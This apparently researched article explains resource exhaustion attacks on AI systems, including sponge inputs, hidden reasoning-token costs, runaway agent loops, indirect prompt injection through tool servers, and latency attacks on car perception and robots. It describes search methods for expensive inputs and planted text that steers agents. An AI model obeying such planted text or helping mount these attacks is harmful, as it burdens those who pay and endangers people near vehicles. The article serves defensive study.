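# Resource exhaustion attacks on AI systems: sponge inputs, induced overthinking and endless agent loops

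## How AI systems spend computation and why one request can cost so much

A resource exhaustion attack makes a computer system use up a limited resource, such as processor time, memory, energy or money. Attackers usually do this to AI systems through inputs that make a model do far more work than its task needs. The system then answers late, runs up a large bill or keeps running until it hits a limit.

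Most security research on machine learning has dealt with altered inputs that make a model give a wrong answer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classes these as attacks on integrity and distinguishes them from attacks on availability, which make a system slow or expensive to use. An attack on availability can leave the answers correct, so an operator who checks only the answers may miss it. Early work in 2020 studied sponge examples, which are inputs built to maximise the energy or time a neural network uses to process them. Language models have since widened the problem, because the length of their output, and therefore the cost, can vary enormously between requests.

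### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. To produce a reply, the model uses all the text so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Generation normally stops when the software picks the end-of-sequence token, a vocabulary entry that marks the end of the output.

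In this procedure, only the end-of-sequence token determines the length of a reply. If that token had the same probability at every step, a probability of 1 in 200 would produce replies averaging 200 tokens, and 1 in 20,000 would produce replies averaging 20,000. In practice the probability changes from step to step, but anything that keeps it low makes the output longer.

Reasoning models also produce longer output because they write reasoning tokens to work through the problem before answering. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* puts the number at a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem's complexity. OpenAI hides these tokens from the customer but charges for them as output. In the guide's sample record of a request, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so hidden text accounts for about 86% of the output charge.

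The models adjust how much they reason to suit the task, which saves money on easy questions but also creates the weakness. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the amount of reasoning depends on how the model interprets the input, and whoever writes the input can influence that. Even without an attacker, models may keep reasoning after it has stopped improving the answer, which researchers call overthinking.

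### From tokens to money

Serving a request takes two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the hardware can process them in parallel. The second stage, decode, generates the reasoning and the answer. Here each token depends on the one before it, so the work has to proceed in sequence, and at every step the hardware must fetch stored data about all the earlier text from memory. Liu and colleagues use a simple approximation for the total:

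cost ≈ price per token × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + output tokens)

"Output tokens" here means the visible answer. The formula assumes that every token costs the same, which is accurate enough to show where the money is spent but leaves out two things.

Each new token takes more computation to generate as an output grows. A standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, compares each new token with all the text before it. After a prompt of *m* tokens, the first new token involves about *m* comparisons, the next *m* + 1, and so on, which for *n* new tokens adds up to roughly *nm* + *n*²/2. When the prompt is short relative to the output, doubling the output roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to *n* and can account for most of the total when outputs are of moderate length, so treating computation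 as proportional to output length is often reasonably accurate.

Providers also charge different prices for input and output. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* listed prices in October 2026 of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with reasoning counted as output. At those rates, a 1,000-token prompt that leads to 500 tokens of reasoning and answer costs 3.5 cents. If the same prompt led the model to write until it reached its maximum output of 128,000 tokens, the cost would be $6.41, an amplification factor of about 183 in dollars relative to the 500-token reply.

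Long inputs also raise the cost of a request. OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a request with the largest permitted input and output costs about $28 at standard rates, before any tool fees. The maximum cost of a single model call is therefore high, but it is known in advance.

### Agents, tool servers and planted text

That ceiling covers one call, but many systems now make a long series of calls. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs a tool request, software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model processes the result and outputs either another request or a final answer. For example, an agent asked to book dinner on Friday might check a calendar, search for restaurants, find the first choice full and search again.

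Each pass through the loop is a new request that adds to the total computation, although the user sees only one question and one answer. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, says a single user request can trigger extended reasoning, further model calls, queries to outside services and repeated retries of a failed step, adding up to dozens or hundreds of operations.

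Many of an agent's tools come from tool servers, which are programs that provide tools, commonly through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For example, a weather company might run a server with one tool that takes a city's name and returns a forecast. The company running the agent often doesn't control the server, but whatever the server returns is added to the text the model reads next.

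This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in a document, web page or tool result to change how a model reading it behaves. For instance, a hotel's web page could contain a hidden sentence telling any AI travel assistant to rank that hotel first. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, also quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes the problem to the design of language models. He says "instructions and data share one channel", so nothing reliably separates the page an agent is reading from the instructions it is following.

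Planted text can exhaust resources simply by giving the agent more work, without making it do anything forbidden. The attacker does not need an account with the targeted service, because the agent reads the planted text while handling an ordinary user's request.

### Many cheap requests or one expensive one

The familiar way to overload a server is to send it more requests than it can handle. Defenders respond by limiting how many requests each sender may make, filtering suspicious traffic and keeping spare capacity. These defenses are based on the number or size of requests. Gu and colleagues argue that attacks on a model's computation often get past them because the attacks exploit the amount of work each request causes. One well-formed request of normal length can occupy a model for as long as hundreds of ordinary ones.

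Older software has the same kind of weakness, and Gu and colleagues name hash-collision and regular-expression attacks as the closest parallels. A hash table stores each item in a slot calculated from the item's name. When items are spread evenly over the slots, finding one takes about the same short time however many there are. If an attacker submits names that all lead to the same slot, a simple table has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, so storing *n* items takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text. Some matching programs try one way of fitting the pattern, then back up and try another if it fails. For certain patterns, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so even a short text can require a very large number.

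In both cases a program that is fast on average has a much slower worst case, and the attacker supplies an input that triggers it. Programmers can often fix such flaws permanently by choosing a better algorithm. This is harder with a language model, because part of what customers pay for is its ability to spend more effort on some requests than on others. A hard mathematical problem may justify 50,000 reasoning tokens, and no one can tell from the count alone whether the work was worthwhile.

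A large amplification factor does not always mean serious harm. Gu and colleagues stress that the result depends on how much slack the surrounding system has, whether a timeout already cuts off the extra work, whether delayed requests pile up in a queue, and what the system does when an answer arrives late. A tenfold delay may not matter in an overnight batch job, but in a car's vision system it could mean that the car detects a pedestrian too late to brake.

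### Who waits and who pays

Extra computation can cause denial of service, which makes a system slow or unavailable to its legitimate users. It can also cause denial of wallet, which runs up the bill of whoever pays for the computation, even if every user still gets a prompt answer. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers both in its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The entry describes denial of wallet as a high volume of operations that exploits pay-per-use pricing, but a small number of very expensive requests has the same effect on the bill.

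An attack often both slows a service and raises its running costs, but a defence against the slowdown can increase the costs further. A cloud service that automatically rents more machines under heavy load will stay responsive during an attack, but its owner will pay for the extra machines.

Who receives it depends on how the system is sold:

- **Pay-per-token access.** A developer who builds on a model through its application programming interface (API) pays for every token, including tokens that a stranger caused. If a shop puts a chatbot on its website, the shop pays for whatever visitors get the chatbot to do. The model's provider earns revenue from the extra tokens, though it may also have to handle a capacity problem.
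- **Flat subscriptions.** When users pay a fixed monthly fee, the provider bears nearly all the cost of an extra-long reply. Liu and colleagues build their case for attacks on providers around this arrangement. They cite a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users' polite phrases to ChatGPT had cost the company "tens of millions of dollars".
- **Self-hosting.** An organisation that runs a model on its own machines gets no bill per token. It pays for electricity and hardware, and because the number of machines is fixed, an attack shows up mainly as a queue. On rented machines that scale with demand, the bill returns.

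These arrangements also change. OpenAI has published per-token rates for ChatGPT, and customers who pay those rates bear the cost of a long reply instead of the company. Subscription quotas also shift some of the burden to users, because useless reasoning uses up their allowance even when there is no extra charge.

### What "never halts" means

These attacks are often described as causing endless reasoning or agents that never halt, meaning that the system doesn't finish by itself and runs until it reaches a limit. A model's output limit caps how much it can write in one reply, and its context window caps the total amount of text it can work with in a request. A timeout may end a call that has taken too long, and a spending budget may block the next one.

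According to OpenAI's guide, a model can reach its output limit before it has produced any visible text, and the customer still pays for the prompt and the reasoning. In the example above, that would be $6.41 for an empty reply. An agent can cost even more, because a limit on each model call does not restrict the number of calls. If no limit covers the whole task, a runaway loop can continue for as long as the account has credit.

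There is no general method for inspecting a task beforehand to see if it would run forever and should be rejected. This result goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will halt. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "loops". The checker's answer about that program would always be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

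The theorem applies to programs in general, so software can still recognise particular kinds of loop. But an agent that can write and run code may face almost any computation, and nobody can reliably predict whether each one will end. Even an agent that is certain to halt might first take a million pointless steps. Defenders therefore rely on limits on tokens, steps, time or money, which require no prediction but sometimes cut off legitimate work.

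### How OWASP ranks the risk

OWASP ranked unbounded consumption tenth in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The risk rose to sixth in the next edition, published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), according to both the security company Invicti, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and the trade magazine report *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For this one, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident record for one-quarter. Invicti links the rise to a change in how OWASP frames the risk, with less emphasis on denial of service and more on the gap between the attacker's costs and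 the victim's. Given the weights, the higher ranking is mainly evidence that practitioners worry more about the problem than before, and only weak evidence of how often it occurs.

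## Sponge examples: inputs that raise a network's energy use and delay

The term "sponge example" comes from *Sponge Examples* (2020), by Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Cambridge. They asked whether two inputs of the same size can make a neural network use very different amounts of energy. Size here means the number of characters or pixels, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a longer text or a larger picture. They found two ways energy use can differ. One mainly affects language models and the other mainly affects image models, and the first turned out to be far more serious.

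Their analysis starts from the physics of a chip:

energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time

Static power is what the chip draws when idle, and dynamic power rises with the share of its circuits that are switching. Someone who controls only the input can make the chip busier or keep it running longer. Both depend on how many calculations the network performs and how often it fetches data from memory. Shumailov and colleagues used estimates in which fetching one number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules, about 527 times the 3.7 picojoules needed to multiply two numbers.

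### Why texts of equal length can need unequal work

Before a language model reads a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A familiar word usually becomes one token, while an unfamiliar one becomes several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word that becomes four tokens. With one letter mistyped, it still has 16 letters but becomes seven tokens.

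Output length matters too, since an input that delays the end-of-sequence token causes extra passes through the network. The work of relating input to output grows with the product of the input and output token counts, so doubling both roughly quadruples it.

### Searching for expensive inputs

An attacker without access to the model's internals can use a genetic algorithm. It starts with random inputs, measures the time or energy each one takes, keeps those that take the most, then combines and randomly alters them to make the next batch. An attacker targeting a remote service only needs to measure its response time.

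An attacker who has the model's parameters can search more directly. For images, the researchers used the network's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the values inside the network. This doesn't work directly on text, because letters can't change by small amounts. For text, they kept the genetic algorithm but scored each candidate by the number of operations it would cause instead of timing it.

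Shumailov and colleagues also considered an attacker who can't inspect the target model or measure its energy use and delay, and so has to reuse inputs that raised them in another model.

### Results on language models

The group tested the text-classification model RoBERTa and several translation models on an ordinary processor, on a graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that runs most neural networks) and on a simulated chip designed for neural networks. The table gives amplification factors on the GPU for an attacker with access to the model. The baseline is ordinary text of the same length from each task's test data.

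| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German, 2016 model | 15 | 1.6× | 27.8× | 24.2× |
| English to German, 2018 model | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
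| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

The abstract of a Cambridge talk on *Sponge Examples* reports that energy use increases by a factor of 10 to 200. The revised paper of May 2021, the source of the figures here, reports a factor of about 30.

On the pronoun task, random characters produced half the effect of the sponge examples, so an attacker could do a lot of damage there without any search. On English to German translation, random text used only about one and a half times as much energy as ordinary text, while the sponge examples used about thirty times as much. This is probably because random characters split into many tokens but don't reliably make the model produce long output, whereas the search found inputs that also lengthen the output.

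Sponge examples made for one English–German translator raised its energy use and delay by factors of 26 to 43. When the researchers sent the same inputs to three other translation models, the factors were about 1.6 to 3.3. An attacker without access to the target can therefore cause some slowdown, but should expect a much smaller one.

Later work found that changing a single character or token can be enough. Gu and colleagues describe NMTSloth, a 2022 study of translation systems in which such changes increased processor time by 85% to 3,153%. All these models are small and old by today's standards, but newer language models end their output in the same way.

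### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues then attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without any knowledge of its internals. They limited each input to 50 characters, although the service accepted up to 10,000, and used only the response time to guide their search. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average. In all four runs, they found inputs that took several seconds, and the slowest took 6 seconds, 6,000 times the average for ordinary text. The service translated some of the 50-character inputs into text thousands of characters long, which suggests that output length caused the delay. It still gave these translations confidence scores above 0.9.

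The factor of 6,000 compares the slowest reply with the average ordinary one, and response times varied widely among the candidate inputs, perhaps because Azure stored and reused earlier results. The baseline is also so small that almost any noticeable delay would produce a very large ratio. Gu and colleagues recommend stating the baseline in such cases. The absolute delay of 6 seconds, for a short sentence that should have taken no noticeable time, is more informative here than the ratio. The researchers could not measure Azure's energy use, so their suggestion that it also rose by a factor in the thousands is an inference from their laboratory results.

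They also did not try to take the service down. They made about 200,000 paid queries, sent them one at a time and ran the experiment at night in the data centre's time zone to limit the effect on Microsoft. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much other customers would have suffered in a real attack. It does suggest that the provider would have borne the cost of the extra computation because, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, providers set prices per query based on average hardware efficiency. They notified Microsoft and worked with the company to add sponge examples to a catalogue of attacks on AI run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

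### Images and the value of a zero

Image classifiers normally resize every picture to the same dimensions and return one label, so an attacker can't raise their energy use with larger inputs or longer outputs. The attacker can instead try to reduce the number of zeros among the network's internal values, because some hardware saves energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros.

A neural network passes numbers called activations from layer to layer. Many image models apply a function called ReLU after most layers, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to the result, so some specialised chips save energy and time by skipping those multiplications and compressing the zeros in memory. Researchers call a high proportion of zeros activation sparsity. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces these savings, even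 if the network's answer stays the same. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020) describes an attack on this weakness, and *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can also build the effect into a model during training.

The effect on images was small. Across seven well-known classifiers, Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use on the simulated chip by only 1 to 3% compared with ordinary photographs. A better search would not help much. For one of the classifiers, ResNet-18, skipping zeros reduced the simulated chip's energy use on ordinary photographs by about 13%. An attack on sparsity can at most cancel that reduction, so even an image that left no zeros would raise energy use by only about 15%. Random noise took a lot of energy to process as text, but as an image it took less than ordinary photographs because it triggered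 fewer activations.

Most GPUs would not show even this small effect. Gu and colleagues note that dense kernels, the standard GPU programs for matrix arithmetic, generally do not skip scattered zeros. These kernels perform the same multiplications for every image of a given size. Shumailov and colleagues found the differences on GPUs too small to observe reliably, although a statistical analysis detected them. They concluded that only hardware able to exploit scattered zeros is vulnerable.

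The values in an input can still affect a GPU's power draw in another way. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that power depends mainly on how much the numbers change from one row or column of a matrix to the next. Blocks of zeros still drew power because the hardware didn't pause any circuits. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews several such experiments, including a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues in which different input values changed power by nearly 40%, while the running time stayed the same to within microseconds. These experiments measured matrix multiplication and did not test attacks on neural networks. An attacker might still be able to waste electricity on an ordinary GPU, but through a different mechanism and without delaying the answer.

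### Plain pictures work as well as crafted ones

Four years later, Müller and Quiring, two researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, explained how the image attacks worked. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) reported that crafted sponge images and the photographs that left the fewest zero activations both had large, flat areas of a single colour.

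The explanation involves three successive steps in the network. First, a convolution compares small patches of the image with a pattern, such as an edge. A flat area matches no pattern well, so its responses cluster tightly around zero, while a busy picture produces widely spread responses. Next, batch normalisation rescales each response *x* using numbers fixed during training:

output = γ(*x* − μ)/√(*v* + ε) + β

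Here μ and *v* are the average and variance that the network recorded during training, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When γ is positive, the output is above zero if *x* exceeds the threshold

θ = μ − β√(*v* + ε)/γ

The last step is ReLU, which keeps every response above the threshold θ and sets the rest to zero. Müller and Quiring found that θ is more often negative than positive in common networks. If θ were −0.1, ReLU would keep all the responses from a flat picture whose responses lay between −0.05 and 0.05. If a busy picture produced responses spread evenly between −1 and 1, ReLU would set 45% of them to zero.

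This made the slow search unnecessary. The earlier methods took from about 23 minutes to more than two hours per image on the researchers' machines. Nearly uniform images took almost no time to generate and produced the highest proportion of non-zero activations on three of the seven classifiers. On ResNet-18, the average proportion was 59% for ordinary photographs, 67% for both kinds of crafted sponge image and 71% for nearly uniform images. The hundred most effective photographs in a standard collection reached 68%.

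A filter for strange or manipulated images would therefore miss some of the inputs that use the most energy. Shumailov and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2020, when they found that some subjects, such as greenhouses and howler monkeys, consistently produced fewer zeros than others. The images also transfer well between networks, because the same three steps occur in all the classifiers tested.

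According to Gu and colleagues, a later study could not reproduce the original image results and found an energy increase of at most about 3%. Müller and Quiring rebuilt both search methods and obtained proportions of non-zero activations close to the original ones, with average differences below 0.04. They did not measure energy, so their results don't show a greater threat to image classifiers. Sponge inputs do seem to leave fewer activations at zero, but this has little effect on energy use in these networks.

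### Spiking networks, where activity sets the energy bill

Zeros affect energy use much more in a spiking neural network. Its neurons send nothing until their input builds up past a threshold, then send a brief signal, called a spike, to the neurons connected to them. Chips designed for these networks do almost nothing between spikes, which makes them attractive for battery-powered sensors. Each spike causes one "synaptic operation" for every connection it travels along. The energy used is roughly the number of these operations multiplied by a fixed amount per operation, which is 23.6 picojoules on Intel's Loihi-1 chip.

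Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, attacked three such networks, which recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. With full access to each network, they searched for changes tailored to each input. These changes multiplied synaptic operations by 1.5, 1.6 and 2.6 respectively, and each network kept its original answer in at least 98% of cases. The changes affected at most slightly more than 1% of the input. But the search took about four minutes on a powerful data-centre GPU for each gesture recording, which lasted less than a second and a half, so the method is too slow to keep up with a live sensor.

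Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore also computed a single fixed pattern in advance and applied it to every input. This is more practical but much weaker, with factors of 1.09 to 1.24, and easier to notice, because accuracy fell by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points. They regard the fixed pattern as the realistic threat and suggest that a compromised sensor driver or a light in a camera's view could deliver it, but they tested it only on recorded data.

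The extra energy use is small in absolute terms. For a gesture sensor making one decision per second, the fixed pattern would use an estimated 70 extra joules a day, or about 7 watt-hours a year, which is roughly half the charge of a typical phone battery. It could still matter for a tiny sensor that has to run for months, because a 9% increase in energy use means about 8% less running time if the network is the only thing using the battery. These figures are estimated from operation counts and leave out the chip's idle power and some of its other work.

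### A cut-off and its price

Shumailov and colleagues propose a simple defence. Before deploying a model, the operator measures how much time or energy ordinary inputs need and sets a limit based on the results. If an input reaches the limit, the system stops processing it and returns an error. They add that rate limits alone are not enough.

A cut-off works well against the translation attacks, because malicious inputs use far more resources than ordinary ones. If the limit were three times the average resource use, a sponge example that would have used 28 times the average would stop after about a tenth of its work. An attacker could still nearly triple the resource use of each request by sending inputs that stay just below the limit. A cut-off helps image classifiers little, because it could save only a few per cent, and a limit strict enough to reject sponge images would also reject some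 ordinary photographs.

A limit based on everyday text could reject legitimate inputs such as a chemist's abstract or a badly scanned letter, because rare technical terms, unusual names and typing errors split into more tokens than common words do. Gu and colleagues point out that how many honest users are affected depends on the operator's choice of threshold, not the attacker's effort. Operators have tended to set generous limits. NMTSloth examined 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation. If an ordinary sentence needs 25 tokens, a cap of 500 still allows a twentyfold increase in output.

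An error message is also inadequate when a machine has to act immediately. For systems such as a self-driving car's cameras, Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing for the worst case from the start and providing a fallback. They cite draft safety standards under which a car that can't determine what to do slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. That may prevent a crash, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the car would still succeed.

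## Slowed perception in vehicles and robots

A self-driving car's perception software must find the vehicles, people and signs in camera images many times a second and pass their positions to the software that plans the car's path and controls its brakes. If correct positions arrive a second late, the car responds to a scene that has already changed. Resource exhaustion in a vehicle or robot can therefore cause physical harm.

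In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) made what they describe as the first attack on the speed of a complete object detector. They first tried to reduce the number of zeros inside YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, as Shumailov and colleagues had done with image classifiers. This failed because most of YOLO's internal values were already nonzero. They then targeted a step after the neural network, where the amount of computation depends on what the network has found.

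### Why duplicate boxes cost time

YOLO's network performs the same number of calculations and outputs the same large number of candidate boxes for every image of a given size. Each box has a position, a label and a confidence score, and the software discards those with low scores. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so the detector removes the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring remaining box until it has kept or deleted them all.

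This is quick on an ordinary street scene, because each box that NMS keeps eliminates many others. The worst case is a large number of boxes that barely overlap. Each round then removes only the box it keeps, so *n* candidates require

(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 2) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues call this growth factorial, but the sum shows that it is roughly quadratic, as Gu and colleagues also state.

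The attack adds one precomputed pattern to every image, which makes the detector report thousands of tiny objects that don't exist. On driving photographs, the strongest pattern raised the average number of candidates from 80 to 19,200. This raised the maximum number of comparisons from about 3,000 to 184 million, but NMS time rose only from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds, probably because a GPU makes many comparisons at once. On driving videos, the total time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, slowing the detector from about 40 frames per second to 16.

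At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car travels only about 56 centimetres in the extra time. The loss of accuracy was more serious, because with this pattern the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found in the original photographs. With a milder pattern it found 77% of them, but processing took only 45% longer. Shapira and colleagues altered the images digitally, which a real attacker could do only with access to the car's camera or software.

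Gu and colleagues describe a later study, EVADE, that casts doubt on the practical value of attacks on NMS. Patterns made for one version or size of YOLO did not work on others, and those from *Phantom Sponges* failed even when moved from one collection of driving images to another. YOLOv5 also passes at most 25,000 candidates to NMS, and the newer YOLOv8 at most 8,000. EVADE concluded from timing tests that NMS on a GPU could not exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds at those counts. On a CPU, an attack could delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second.

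### How tracking carries the load into later frames

A detector processes each frame separately, so the car also needs a tracker to follow objects from one frame to the next. The tracker keeps a record, called a track, for each object. For every new frame, it predicts where each tracked object should be, matches the predictions to the new detections and starts new tracks for detections that match nothing. If an object disappears, such as a pedestrian walking behind a van, the tracker keeps its track for a set number of frames in case the object reappears.

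An attacker can exploit this memory with phantom objects that appear in different places in successive frames. If the detector reports up to *D* objects per frame and the tracker remembers lost objects for *R* frames, up to about *R* × *D* tracks can accumulate. Checking each track against *D* new detections takes *R* × *D*² comparisons. For example, 100 detections per frame and a memory of 30 frames could produce 3,000 tracks and 300,000 comparisons per frame, while a street with 20 real objects needs about 400. An attacker can therefore greatly increase the tracker's work even when detections per frame are limited.

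Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, used this effect against four camera pipelines that combined detection with tracking. In the pipeline they considered most typical of real cars, the attack raised the time per frame from about 21 milliseconds to 1,082. A car moving at 15 metres per second would travel almost 16 metres in the extra time. The strongest earlier attack, which targeted only the detector, raised the time per frame to 411 milliseconds.

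Gu and colleagues cite a later test of the same attack on a computer designed for vehicles and robots. The average number of tracks rose from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. A standard score for tracking accuracy fell from 57 to 1. A car would therefore have received late and almost useless tracking data.

Some newer detectors don't need NMS because they avoid producing duplicate boxes. *TrackFlood* (2026) found that attacks can still delay systems that use these detectors, by slowing the tracker instead. According to Gu and colleagues, the detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal. With a small change to the images, total processing time rose by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47, and the system still finished every frame within its 33-millisecond deadline. A much larger change raised the total by a factor of up to 13.5 and made the system miss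 every deadline.

### Simulated crashes and physical delays

Ma and colleagues tested whether such delays could cause accidents by running Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a driving simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and the other took place at a junction with a stop sign. The researchers measured the delays separately and added them to Apollo's perception instead of showing the simulated car altered images, so the test left out the tracking errors that a real attack would also cause. The car crashed in 76 of 80 runs with SlowTrack's delays, in about 30% of runs with delays from two earlier attacks, and in none without an attack.

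These crash rates are rough because each combination of attack, pipeline and scenario had only ten runs. They also don't closely match the measured delays. An earlier attack raised one pipeline's processing time to about 3.2 seconds on test videos, and the simulated car crashed in 10 of 20 runs. SlowTrack raised another pipeline's time to only 0.6 seconds, but the car crashed in 17 of 20. Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they say it is unclear how well the attack would work in the physical world.

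In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector that cost about $500 to cast patterns onto surfaces in two car parks, and filmed the scenes from the viewpoint of a turning car. They then ran the videos through several perception pipelines. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds and ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds, and 99% of it came from tracking. At a parking speed of 3 metres per second, a car would travel 7.5 metres during the average delay. Projected patterns made with the SlowTrack method caused a delay only about a ninth as long.

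The experiment used a real projection and produced real delays, but the driving failures occurred only in simulators. Ma and colleagues report that their attack succeeded in 97% of the simulated tests, where success meant a result such as a collision or a failure to obey a stop sign. No self-driving car crashed in the car parks. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector, including its internal parameters, but not of the tracker.

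Besides cameras, attackers can target lidar, which many self-driving cars use to measure distances with laser pulses. Gu and colleagues describe SlowLiDAR, an attack that significantly delayed six lidar detection systems, though only in digital tests. They also describe CP-FREEZER, which targets cars that share sensor data by radio. Its malicious messages increased processing time more than ninetyfold, to over 3 seconds per frame, and it succeeded in every trial on a real vehicle testbed. None of the perception attacks in the survey's comparison had a full road test.

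### Robots controlled by language models

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a plain-language instruction and produce the robot's movements. *VLALagBench* (2026) explains that these models commonly predict a series of future actions, called an action chunk, in a single call. In its example, the model predicts ten actions, and the robot carries out five before switching to a new chunk. The five unused actions might keep the robot moving if the next chunk is late, but they are based on an older view of the scene. *VLALagBench* notes that existing benchmarks show little about how delay affects a robot's success at its task.

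Published attacks on these models have mostly stopped robots rather than slowed their computation. Gu and colleagues describe FreezeVLA, in which an altered image made three models ignore later instructions in 76% of tests on average. Another attack triggered a protective stop in up to 98% of tests. Neither attack was shown to increase computation, so Gu and colleagues do not count them as latency attacks. A robot that freezes while handling an object can still cause harm, but a limit on computation would not prevent that harm.

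Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, measured delays for a related type of robot, whose vision-language model writes its decision as text. They placed readable text in the camera's view to give the model more to reason about. They tested four such texts with three models on 3,000 road photographs, asking each model for a one-sentence driving decision. Responses took 1.15 to 6.96 times as long, depending on the model and the text. In a separate test on 100 images, unrelated text had almost no effect, so the delay did not come simply from having more words to read.

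The researchers then printed a text on a sign and placed it about two metres from a live camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office. The three models took 4.74, 2.06 and 2.03 times as long to respond as they did without the sign. The scene was static, and the researchers did not measure any effect on driving.

In one example from the road photographs, a model took 8.2 seconds to respond when the image contained unrelated text and 47.7 seconds when it contained the attack text. A car at 15 metres per second would travel 123 metres in 8.2 seconds, so this model would be too slow for emergency braking even without an attack. It could be useful only for decisions that can wait, while faster software controls the vehicle from moment to moment.

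### When a slower model becomes a failed system

Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine whether a slower component makes the whole system fail. One is the share of the total time that the component normally takes. If the stages run one after another and only one slows down, then

new total time = *T* × (1 + *f*(*A* − 1))

where *T* is the normal total, *f* is the slowed stage's normal share of it and *A* is the factor by which that stage slows. Suppose a car's perception normally takes 100 milliseconds, including 20 for one stage. If an attack slows that stage tenfold, it takes 200 milliseconds and the total becomes 280. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 2.7 metres further before the answer arrives. The same tenfold slowdown has very different effects on shorter and longer stages:

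| Normal time for the stage | New total | Extra distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms of 100 ms | 118 ms | 0.27 m |
| 20 ms of 100 ms | 280 ms | 2.7 m |
| 80 ms of 100 ms | 820 ms | 10.8 m |

The largest published slowdown factors can therefore mislead. SlowTrack slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of about 454, but the complete pipeline by a factor of only 28. The formula implies that tracking normally took about 6% of the total time.

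Whether the attack succeeds also depends on how much spare time the system has before its deadline. In the 100-millisecond example, a 150-millisecond deadline leaves 50 milliseconds to spare, so the system would miss it if the 20-millisecond stage slowed by a factor of more than 3.5. With a 300-millisecond deadline, the factor would have to exceed 11, so the tenfold slowdown would not cause a miss. The attacker may be unable to slow the stage enough to cause one, because the detector's design limits how many candidates it can produce.

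Existing limits can also replace one failure with another. If the perception software abandons any frame that takes longer than 150 milliseconds to process, the planning software receives no answer instead of a late one. Shapira and colleagues warn that repeated interruptions would achieve what the attacker wanted, while a limit on candidate boxes could make the detector miss real objects. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a system of several linked models that, with defences in place, either produced almost no output or discarded 96.7% of the data.

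Delays can also accumulate. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames per second, and the software processes them in order at the 16 per second measured under the *Phantom Sponges* attack. After ten seconds, about 140 frames would be waiting, and a delay of 37 milliseconds per frame would have grown into a wait of almost nine seconds for the newest frame. Software that always skips to the newest frame avoids this queue, but phantom tracks can still build up in the tracker's memory.

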